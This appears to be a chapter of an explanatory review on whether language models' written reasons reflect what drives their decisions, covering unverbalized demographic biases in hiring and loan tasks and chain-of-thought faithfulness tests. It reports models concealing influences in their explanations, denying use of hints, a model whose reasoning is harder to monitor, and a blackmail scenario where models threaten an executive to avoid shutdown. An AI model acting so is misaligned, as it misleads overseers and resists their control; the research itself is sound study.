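In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked models whether to interview a candidate, and varied the name and pronouns on the résumé to suggest a different race or gender. Their prompts told the models not to discriminate. With simple prompts, the models treated the groups almost alike. But when Karvonen and Marks added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%, favouring Black over White candidates and women over men.

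Some of the models explained their decisions. Karvonen and Marks checked these explanations with a keyword search and with GPT-4o, and found none that mentioned race or gender. They then examined Claude Sonnet 4 in a setting where it selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10% to 11% more often. Its decisions on 63 résumés changed with the candidate's race or gender, but its reasoning didn't acknowledge either in any of these cases. The instruction not to discriminate may have discouraged the models from writing about race at all, but their explanations would still be incomplete.

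In open models, Karvonen and Marks also located the directions in the hidden states that correspond to race and gender, and moved every candidate to a neutral midpoint along those directions. This reduced the differences to less than 2.5%. It also removed most of a preference that arose when the résumé indicated race only through a college, such as Morehouse, which is historically Black. The models had evidently inferred race from the college and used it, so an attribute can affect a decision even if the prompt doesn't mention it.

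### How to search for unmentioned attributes

Karvonen and Marks chose in advance to look for race and gender. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search so it could also find attributes nobody suspected. They call these "unverbalized biases", using "bias" to mean any systematic effect on decisions, fair or unfair.

Seven models had to reason step by step and then accept or reject each applicant in three tasks: hiring (1,336 résumés for a software engineering job), loan approval (2,500 applications) and university admission (1,500 applications).

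The researchers used o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, to generate candidate attributes that might sway a biased reader, such as the tone of the application. For each task, they sorted the applications into ten groups of similar texts and gave o3 three from each group, without any of the decisions.

Another model then wrote two versions of each application for every attribute. For instance, one version describes a loan applicant as Caucasian and the other describes the same man as African American. A further model checked whether the versions differed in anything else that might matter, and Arcuschin and colleagues dropped 42% of the attributes because too many pairs failed. They dropped résumé length, for example, because the shorter versions also left out accomplishments, which could have justified a preference for the longer ones.

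The researchers also read the models' explanations for the original applications. If more than 30% of the explanations cited an attribute as a reason, the researchers dropped that attribute before further testing. For the remaining attributes, they had the model decide on both versions of each application.

They used McNemar's test to look for changed decisions. Suppose, for example, that a model decides on 200 loan applications, each written once in formal and once in casual language.

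| | Casual version approved | Casual version rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Formal version approved | 110 | 20 |
| Formal version rejected | 6 | 64 |

In 174 cases, the decision was the same for both versions. It changed in the other 26, but some changes would occur even if tone had no effect, because Arcuschin and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7. Chance alone should produce about as many changes in one direction as in the other. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even:

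$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(20-6)^2}{20+6} \approx 7.5$$

Here b is the number of applications the model approved only in the formal version, and c is the number approved only in the casual version. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 0.6% of the time, well below the usual 5% threshold. The effect size is (20 − 6) / 200, or 7 percentage points. Like an AMCE, it is an average change in the probability of approval.

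The usual 5% limit is too lenient for a search through many attributes. Among 100 attributes with no effect, about five would pass by luck. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore divided the 5% by the number of attributes (the Bonferroni correction). With 100 attributes, the limit becomes 0.05%, and tone would fail. If the same proportions held in 800 applications, the statistic would be four times as large and tone would pass easily. The researchers started with about 200 applications and added more in stages, with stricter limits early on to account for repeated testing.

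In the last step, Arcuschin and colleagues discarded any attribute that the explanations cited as a reason in more than 30% of the pairs where the decision changed. They used GPT-5-mini to check the explanations for both versions in each pair. Dismissing the attribute as irrelevant counted as citing it, but repeating a detail from the application did not.

GPT-5-mini agreed with human readers on 84% of a sample of 100. It mostly erred by finding citations that the humans didn't see, so it probably missed more real omissions than it reported false ones. The researchers also tested the whole procedure by instructing Gemma 3 27B to favour certain loan applicants, either secretly or openly. The procedure found 34 of the 40 secret preferences and correctly discarded all 40 open ones.

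### The attributes it found

The search flagged 52 cases in which an attribute changed a model's decisions but the model rarely cited it. Some of these cases nearly duplicate each other because the same attribute could appear in different ways, such as gender through a pronoun or a first name. The average effect was 3.4 percentage points.

| Task | Whom the models favoured | Models | Effect (percentage points) |
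|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Women | Five of the seven | 2.8 to 5.1 |
| Hiring | Black candidates | Five of the seven | 2.7 to 5.1 |
| Hiring | Spanish speakers | QwQ-32B | 4.0 |
| Loans | Women | Five of the seven | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Loans | Ethnic or racial minorities | Claude Sonnet 4, QwQ-32B | 2.0 to 6.0 |
| Loans | Religious minorities | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.7 |
| Loans | Applicants with good English | Gemma 3 12B and 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.1 to 4.8 |
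| Loans | Applicants who wrote formally | Gemma 3 12B and 27B | 3.3 to 4.4 |
| Admission | Women | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B | 2.6 to 6.0 |
| Admission | Ethnic or racial minorities | Gemma 3 12B and 27B, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.6 to 5.8 |

Every gender effect favoured women, and every racial or ethnic effect favoured the minority. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected for discrimination, but they have no direct evidence for this.

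For 17 of the 52 effects, the published 95% confidence interval includes zero. The evidence for these effects is stronger than the intervals suggest, because the researchers calculated them with a method for two separate groups, which ignores the pairing. In the invented example, approval rates of 65% and 58% would also not differ significantly if they came from two unrelated groups of 200.

The researchers may not have named every attribute correctly. The job description didn't ask for Spanish, so they tried other languages on four of the models. Spanish had the largest effect in three of them, while French and German had almost none, which suggests that the models were responding partly to the ethnicity that Spanish implies. These tests were small and preliminary, and they didn't include QwQ-32B, the model that showed the original effect.

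One pair of loan applications shows such an omission. Andre Thompson, a 55-year-old janitor, reports an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude found the income suspiciously high for a janitor, raised the possibility of fraud and rejected him. When it described him as African American, Claude called the income strong and approved him. Neither explanation, as quoted, mentions ethnicity. As in the bake-sale question, the explanation may describe a real step, the suspicion of fraud, but leave out what made that step more likely. This pair alone could be due to chance, and the evidence for an effect of ethnicity comes from all 1,490 pairs together.

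### Attributes that mattered and were mentioned

Many attributes changed decisions and also appeared in the explanations. In hiring, living near the job raised the acceptance rate by 20.0 points, a stated willingness to learn by 18.0 and international experience by 11.5. The explanations cited each of these attributes every time the decision changed.

Arcuschin and colleagues found that QwQ-32B cited 96 of the 99 attributes that significantly affected its loan decisions. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which shares a base model with QwQ but lacks its reasoning training, cited 104 of 107. Both models rarely omitted an influential attribute, and reasoning training made no visible difference. The same paper reports that Chua and Evans had found a large difference with planted cues, which reasoning models mentioned in 59% of cases and other models in 7%. How often a model mentions planted cues may therefore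 be a poor guide to how often it mentions ordinary attributes that affect its decisions.

A model's explanations can also mention an attribute in one task and omit it in another. On loans, Gemma 3 12B favoured applicants with good English by 3.5 points, but its explanations cited their English in 1.0% of the changed decisions. In hiring, the same attribute had an effect of 21.5 points, and the explanations cited it 79% of the time.

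Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographics far more often than the other models. In university admissions, 67.5% of its ordinary explanations mentioned whether an applicant seemed to belong to a racial minority, compared with 6.0% for GPT-4.1. It often counted minority status in the applicant's favour. On loans, it sometimes noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant. The procedure counts this as citing the attribute, so it can't catch a model that calls an attribute irrelevant but is influenced by it anyway. Grok's frequent mentions of demographics only partly explain its clean record. The search flagged 27 attributes in other models but not in Grok, and it dropped 17 of these for Grok because they had no significant effect on its decisions.

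### Whether the effects are too small to mention

An average effect of 3 or 4 points doesn't measure how much an attribute contributes to one decision. Most applications may be so strong or so weak that no small detail could change the outcome, and these pull the average down. The small average therefore doesn't show that the effect was too slight to mention in every case, although explanations have to be selective and the largest effects did appear in the text.

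The logit model can separate the two quantities. Suppose an attribute adds the same weight w to the logit of approval in every application, and that an application without the attribute has odds o of approval. With the attribute, its odds are e^w × o. If the model decides on the two versions independently, then

$$\frac{P(\text{approved only with the attribute})}{P(\text{approved only without it})} = \frac{e^{w}o\,/\,[(1+e^{w}o)(1+o)]}{o\,/\,[(1+e^{w}o)(1+o)]} = e^{w}$$

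The strength of the application cancels out, so w is approximately ln(b/c), where b and c are the two counts from McNemar's test. Arcuschin and colleagues don't report b and c, but for six effects they give the effect size, number of applications and p-value, which are enough to estimate both counts.

| Model and task | Favoured | Effect (points) | Approximate b / c | Weight | Cited when the decision changed |
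|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, loans | Minority ethnicity | 6.0 | 120 / 30 | 1.4 | 1.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B, loans | Formal tone | 4.4 | 95 / 30 | 1.1 | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, admission | Women | 4.3 | 130 / 75 | 0.5 | 10.9% |
| QwQ-32B, hiring | Spanish speakers | 4.0 | 70 / 20 | 1.2 | 11.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, loans | Minority religion | 3.7 | 225 / 130 | 0.5 | 12.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B, loans | Good English | 3.5 | 150 / 70 | 0.7 | 1.0% |

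Claude's preference for minority applicants has a weight of 1.4, larger than the weight of price in the choice of flats (1.2). If Claude would otherwise approve an application half the time, a weight of 1.4 raises the chance of approval to about 80%, so the effect is hardly too small to mention. Religion has a weight of 0.5, which would raise the same chance only to about 63%, so it is more plausible that Claude leaves religion out because its effect is small.

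The counts can also be used to estimate roughly how often a model would cite each attribute if it reported its reasons accurately. If chance produces equally many changes in both directions, ethnicity accounts for about 90 of Claude's 150 changed decisions, or 60%, but Claude cited it in 1.7%. Religion accounts for just over a quarter of the changes, and Claude cited it about half that often. Religion's share of the changes is below the 30% cut-off, so it would have been labeled "unverbalized" even if Claude had cited it in exactly the decisions it changed. The label is therefore stronger evidence of an omission for some of these attributes than for others.

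Karvonen and Marks's results are also hard to explain by effect size. Race and gender shifted Claude's interview rate by 10% to 11% without appearing in its reasoning, while international experience had an effect of 11.5 points in Arcuschin and colleagues' study and always appeared. The studies used different prompts, so the comparison is loose, but the more obvious difference is that international experience, unlike race, is an acceptable reason for hiring someone.

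### Reasons that had no influence

Arcuschin and colleagues' procedure can't find reasons that a model cites but that had no influence, because it discards any attribute the explanations cite often enough, without testing whether it affects the decision. In one hiring sample, 75% of the explanations mentioned seniority, which was enough for the procedure to drop it.

Other evidence on whether models cite reasons that barely affect their decisions is mixed. Models almost never mentioned the label border in Freedman and Toni's control. But in Matton and colleagues' study, GPT-4o and Claude always cited what the wheelchair user and the jogger were doing, though this hardly affected their answers. Readers will find it much harder to spot a reason that had no effect when it is plausible than when it is absurd.

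An explanation can leave out the method a model used and describe a different one instead. Barez and colleagues recount that Claude 3.5 Haiku, when asked how it had added 36 and 59, described carrying digits from one column to the next, as children learn to do. An analysis of the network found that it had partly relied on something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size, which its explanation didn't mention.

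### What a missing attribute shows

An attribute's absence from a model's list of considerations is strong evidence that it played no part only if the model usually lists the attribute when it matters. Claude cited ethnicity in only about 3% of the cases that ethnicity tipped (1.7 / 60), even if all its citations fell in those cases. If a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that ethnicity tipped a particular decision, Claude's failure to list it should lower that estimate only to about 9.7%, and by even less if Claude sometimes lists ethnicity when it didn't matter. If a model lists an attribute 95% of the time when it matters, and never otherwise, the attribute's absence should lower the estimate from 10% to about 0.6%.

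So if a list omits living near the job, that may be evidence that the model didn't weigh it, but omitting race is almost no evidence either way. Asking the model directly about a suspected influence may not help. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes reasoning models that used a hint in a question to answer it but denied seeing one. If the model mentions an attribute only occasionally, several lists for the same choice are better than one, but Zaman and Srivastava's results for metadata and black squares suggest that some influences would still be missing.

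In a conjoint study, the researcher can add a suspected attribute to the profiles, but this works only for attributes that someone has thought of. Arcuschin and colleagues' automated search has the same limit, since it tests only the attributes that o3 proposes. It can also miss effects. In five runs on Gemma 3 12B's loan decisions, it found a preference for women every time but a preference for ethnic minorities only twice.

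### Access to the reasoning of newer models

Arcuschin and colleagues studied seven models from 2025, and the size of each effect may be quite different in the models of late 2026. However, omissions have not become easier to detect. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that the reasoning of its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Fortune (2026) reported that part of Astra's reasoning isn't in natural language, though OpenAI researchers responded that they had limited the extent of this.

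Providers often show outside researchers only a summary of the model's reasoning. If an attribute is missing from the summary, researchers can't tell whether it was also missing from the full reasoning. They can ask the model to give reasons in its visible answer, but a model that also does hidden reasoning may have made its choice before it writes them. Comparing decisions on paired applications requires no access to the reasoning, so researchers can still measure whether an attribute affects decisions.

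## Removing or rewriting a stated reason to see whether the choice changes

Comparing paired applications shows whether an attribute affects a model's decisions, but not whether the model's sentence about that attribute does. A model that chose flat B for its quiet street might have chosen it without writing that the street is quiet, because the question already gave the noise levels. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that text before an answer doesn't necessarily cause it.

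To find out whether a chain of thought affects a model's answer, researchers cut it short, insert errors, delete sentences or have the model write part of it again, and then check whether the answer changes.

### Text as a cause and text as an accompaniment

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, describe the possibilities with causal diagrams. Applied to attributes, a causal chain means that the model reads about an attribute, writes about it, and chooses on the basis of what it wrote:

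$$\text{attribute} \rightarrow \text{text} \rightarrow \text{choice}$$

With a common cause, the attribute affects the choice directly, and the text only accompanies it:

$$\text{text} \leftarrow \text{attribute} \rightarrow \text{choice}$$

The rationale can read the same in both cases, but the model should react differently to changes in the text and in the question.

| Change | Causal chain | Common cause |
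|---|---|---|
| Alter the text, keep the question | Choice changes | Choice stays the same |
| Alter the question, keep the text | Choice stays the same | Choice changes |

If both alterations change the choice, the attribute works partly through the text and partly around it.

Bao and colleagues ran both kinds of test on arithmetic and logic problems. In one, they replaced digits in the model's reasoning at random. In the other, they left the problem unchanged but added a remark to the instructions saying that a wrong answer was correct.

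| GPT-3.5 Turbo, share correct | Own reasoning | Digits altered in the reasoning | Wrong answer suggested in the instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding large numbers | 78.2% | 76.4% | 22.8% |
| Word problems | 74.2% | 1.8% | 74.6% |

GPT-3.5 followed its written reasoning on word problems even when the reasoning was wrong, but largely ignored it on addition, presumably because it could add the numbers in the question directly. Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, repeated the tests with newer models. Altering the visible reasoning hardly affected GPT-4's accuracy on addition (99.8% to 99.4%), but reduced DeepSeek-R1's from 99.6% to 27.8%. The written reasoning can therefore affect one model's answers much more than another's on the same task. Fu and colleagues attribute such differences to reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

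Models seem to make some decisions before writing out their reasoning. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied whether reasoning models would call an external tool, and could sometimes predict the decision from a model's hidden states before it wrote anything. Pushing the hidden states towards the other decision reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test, and the text often rationalised the reversal. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) found 71 cases in which a model gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions. In most models, the reasoning stayed very similar across the two answers, but GPT-4o's reasoning changed with its answer.

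### Cutting the text short and inserting errors

Lanham and colleagues established several of the tests still in use, using a 175-billion-parameter assistant model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one test, they cut the chain of thought short after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions and more than 60% of the time on algebra problems.

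In another test, Lanham and colleagues had a second model insert a mistake into one sentence of the reasoning and let the original model continue from there. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. When the second model changed the 24% to 20%, the original model calculated 6% instead of 7.2%, and it picked 4.67% because 6% wasn't among the options. They also replaced all of the reasoning with dots, which did not improve accuracy, so the benefit of reasoning didn't come merely from the extra computation that a longer text allows.

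*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) applied the cutting test to newer models, using maths, logic and science problems on which reasoning made a clear difference. Usually, a single sentence took the model most of the way to its final answer. Gemma 4 often reached that point after 13% to 23% of its text, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. The text after that point still included doubts and rechecking, but cutting it made no difference.

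When Scalena and colleagues changed half of the numbers in the later text, 28% of gpt-oss-20b's answers changed. So a sentence that is unnecessary for an answer can still change it when the sentence is corrupted. If a wrong statement about noise changes which flat a model picks, the text affects its choice, but this doesn't show that the model needed the correct statement.

*Think Before You Lie* (2026) used the cutting test on dilemmas with two options, which are closer to choices between flats. It also counted how often an instruction to reason changed the answer before the model had written any reasoning. This control helps separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of the written reasons.

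To test whether a stated reason affects a choice, researchers also have to change the reason itself and let the model draw its own conclusion. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) describes a navigation system that mentioned a sign pointing left and concluded that it should turn left. The researchers swapped "left" and "right" in such conclusions to test whether the text drove the decision. This tests whether the system follows a conclusion it has already written, not whether the sign influenced it. In the example of the flats, it would be like changing "so I choose B" to "so I choose A" instead of changing the remark about noise.

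### Deleting a sentence

The simplest way to test a stated reason is to delete it and leave the rest of the text unchanged. This often has little effect. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that single deletions gave no useful results because the model could recover the answer from other steps. A list of reasons has the same redundancy. If the model later writes "overall, the quiet street outweighs the higher rent", deleting its earlier remark about the street removes almost no information.

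When a stated reason is deleted, the model needs to rewrite everything after it. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) replaced individual steps with incorrect ones in ten problems, had the model rewrite everything that followed, and still found that many steps were dispensable.

### Thought Anchors

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of rewriting, which it calls resampling, to measure the importance of each sentence S as follows.

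1. They keep the text up to and including S and have the model finish it 100 times.
2. They cut the text just before S and have the model finish it another 100 times. It writes some other sentence, T, where S used to be.
3. If T means much the same as S, the continuation says little about what happens without S. They compare the sentences using embeddings, which represent meanings as lists of numbers, and keep only continuations in which T is sufficiently different.
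4. They compare the answers from the two groups.

$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{KL}\big(p(\text{answer without } S)\,\|\,p(\text{answer with } S)\big)$$

D_KL, which Matton and colleagues also used for changes to a question, measures the distance between two sets of probabilities. The comparison is a real experiment on the text, because the model and settings are fixed and each continuation depends only on the words so far. However, it compares S with whatever else the model tends to write at that point.

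Bogdan and colleagues tested DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on ten maths problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They analysed one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem, averaging 144 sentences. By one measure, sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt were more important than calculations. When the researchers instead forced the model to answer immediately after each sentence, calculations seemed the most important.

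One problem shows why the two methods give different results. The task is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19, because each of the five base-16 digits corresponds to four binary digits, but the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero doesn't count. The model's first estimate is 20. The thirteenth sentence of its reasoning proposes converting the number to decimal and then to binary. The model's chance of eventually answering correctly rises sharply at that point, before it has calculated anything. An immediate answer would still be wrong, so the cutting test assigns no importance to that sentence and attributes the success to the later arithmetic, which the model would have done anyway.

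Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, point out that this measure doesn't show whether a sentence made an answer more or less likely. It also becomes unreliable if the model nearly always writes the same sentence, because few continuations lack it. They instead measure how much a sentence changes the probability of the model's original final answer. In one solution, a sentence suggesting there might be an error in the setup didn't change this probability, while a similar sentence about a particular coordinate raised it from about 52% to 94%.

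Du and colleagues also asked language models to find the important sentences by reading the text. Even the best model did far worse than was possible using the measurements. Readers of a list of reasons may also be unable to tell which one affected the choice.

### A worked example

Suppose a model has to choose between car A, which is cheaper, and car B, which did better in crash tests. The model lists its considerations, including "B is safer", and chooses B.

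A researcher keeps the rationale up to and including a sentence about safety and generates 100 continuations. She then cuts the text just before that sentence and generates continuations until she has 100 whose first sentence isn't about safety.

| Continuations | Number | Chose B | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the sentence | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| Without the sentence | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| Without it, but safety comes up later | 75 | 60 | 80% |
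| Without it, and safety never comes up | 25 | 10 | 40% |

The sentence appears to raise the share of B by 10 percentage points. With groups of 100, the standard error of this difference is about 6 points, so it could easily be chance. But in 75 of the 100 continuations without the sentence, the model wrote about safety later, and in those it chose B as often as it did with the sentence. In the other 25, which never mentioned safety, it chose B only 40% of the time. Using only those 25 as the comparison group raises the difference to 40 points, and the importance by Bogdan and colleagues' formula from 0.03 to 0.38. The original comparison mostly measured the effect of mentioning safety now rather than later.

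The 40 points may be an overestimate, though, because the 25 continuations that don't mention safety are not a random sample. Perhaps the model wrote at length about a tight budget in many of them, which led it both to skip safety and to choose the cheaper car. A fairer comparison would replace each new remark about safety as it appeared and let the model continue, so no continuation had to be discarded.

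### Whether a stated reason caused blackmail

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) used resampling to test whether the reasons a model writes affect its decisions. In the main scenario, a model working as a company's email assistant learns that an executive is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Some models threaten to expose him after writing sentences such as "My primary goal is survival."

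Macar and colleagues took 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail from each of four open models and generated 100 continuations per sentence. Bogdan and colleagues' measure of importance gave similar scores to every kind of sentence. Macar and colleagues suspected that the models were restating the deleted ideas, so they resampled until the idea no longer reappeared. They call the number of attempts this took the idea's resilience. They then recalculated importance using only continuations in which the idea never reappeared.

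Plans, such as a decision to email the executive about the affair, now had the largest effect. Statements about survival took about one to four attempts to remove and had an importance of only 0.001 to 0.003. At an average importance of 0.003, removing them changed the rate of blackmail by at most about 4 percentage points on average. Macar and colleagues conclude that these statements worked more like rationalisations than causes, but they describe this as a null finding that is not definitive.

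The result applies to the written sentences about survival, but not necessarily to the motive. The emails about the shutdown stay in the prompt, so a model could act to prevent it without writing about survival. Testing for that motive would require removing the shutdown from the emails, just as researchers equalise an attribute in a question.

### Text the model would not have written

Macar and colleagues also tried to discourage blackmail by inserting doubts or ethical concerns into the model's chain of thought. Sentences they wrote or took from other chains of thought had effects close to zero. Sentences the model had produced at that same point had much larger effects and sometimes eliminated blackmail. The models often ignored inserted sentences that didn't fit the surrounding text.

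If a researcher changes "B is safer" to "A is safer" by hand while the question still contains B's better crash results, the model may notice the contradiction and correct it. Its choice would stay the same, but that wouldn't show that the original sentence had no effect. This problem may be smaller in other kinds of task. On maths problems, the model carried on as if nothing had been inserted after 9% of handwritten insertions, compared with 32% of those it wrote itself.

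### Reasons in hiring decisions

Macar and colleagues' hiring experiment comes closer to testing a choice based on attributes. Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview candidates for a mid-level IT job. The researchers used eight prompts on which its decisions varied, and gave each résumé four names, suggesting a Black woman, a Black man, a White woman and a White man. They generated 500 chains of thought for each version and continued each chain once from every sentence. They grouped sentences with similar meanings and calculated how much each group changed the chance of an interview.

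| Sentence | Change in interview rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| "But the question is whether he should be interviewed." | +7.5 |
| "He's managed teams, projects, and budgets." | +3.6 |
| "So maybe he's too senior." | −2.7 |
| "He's bilingual in English and Spanish." | −5.9 |

These effects are among the largest, and each was measured on a single résumé. The sentence that helped most isn't about the candidate. Macar and colleagues suggest that it cues the model that the bar for an interview is lower than the bar for a job.

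The result for Spanish does not necessarily contradict Arcuschin and colleagues' finding that QwQ-32B favoured Spanish speakers in hiring, because the two studies used different models and measured different things. Arcuschin and colleagues changed whether the applicant spoke Spanish, while Macar and colleagues kept the candidate's languages the same and varied only the model's mention of them. Speaking Spanish could help a candidate even if writing about it leads the model to dwell on skills that the job doesn't need.

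The effect of a sentence also depends on what the model has already written. Macar and colleagues report that calling a candidate overqualified strongly encouraged rejection. Yet for four of the eight résumés, their tables list "So maybe he's overqualified" among the sentences that most *favoured* an interview, with effects of 1.0 to 1.3 points. Perhaps the preceding text had already made rejection likely, and "maybe" weakened the case for it. A sentence can therefore be listed as favouring an option even though it gives a reason against it.

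### Why the model wrote the sentence

A sentence that changes the choice may not reveal why the model wrote that sentence. In the hiring experiment, sentences that were more common for Black women than for White men also tended to raise the chance of an interview, with a correlation of .25. Race and gender could affect the decision by changing which acceptable reasons the model writes down. In a regression, the sentences accounted for 77.5% of the difference between the two groups. But this regression did not use resampling, so it can't separate sentences that affect a decision from those that only state it, such as "Therefore, the answer is no".

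Macar and colleagues demonstrated the same problem with planted hints. They gave a model multiple-choice questions along with a remark that a professor favoured a wrong answer. For each of 40 questions on which the hint worked, they picked a chain of thought that led to the hinted answer without mentioning the professor. They then copied longer and longer parts of it into a prompt that contained no hint. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they copied more of the text, usually without a sudden jump at any one sentence. The hint therefore influenced the answer through text that gave other reasons for it.

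Du and colleagues had Qwen3-1.7B judge whether people had behaved badly in 100 everyday situations. Without a hint in the prompt, 58% of its responses contained at least one sentence that clearly affected the verdict. With a hint, only 15% did. This is compatible with Macar and colleagues' apparently opposite finding because Macar and colleagues removed the hint, so only the text could have an effect. Du and colleagues left the hint in place, where it could settle the verdict whatever the model wrote. If a hint and a text are each enough to produce an answer, removing only one of them may not change it.

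The same applies to true reasons. If removing "B is safer" doesn't change the choice, the model may still have chosen car B for its safety, using the crash results in the question. If removing it does change the choice, the model may have written it for an unrelated reason, such as a bias toward B's brand. To check this, the researcher can give both cars the same crash results and have the model write a new list of reasons. If it still claims that B is safer, the crash results can't be the source of the claim. The reason is well supported only if the crash results affect both the choice and what the model writes about safety. Whether the sentence itself also affects the choice is a separate question.

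Most of these tests used maths, logic or exam questions, which often require intermediate steps that a model has trouble doing without writing them out. When a model chooses between two flats described in a table, the table already contains all the information required, so the written reasons could matter much less. They could also matter more, because there is no correct answer to limit their influence. The hiring experiment comes closest to a conjoint study, but it varied only the names independently of the rest of the résumé. It therefore can't show whether the sentences that most affect the choice are the ones about the attributes with the largest decision weights.
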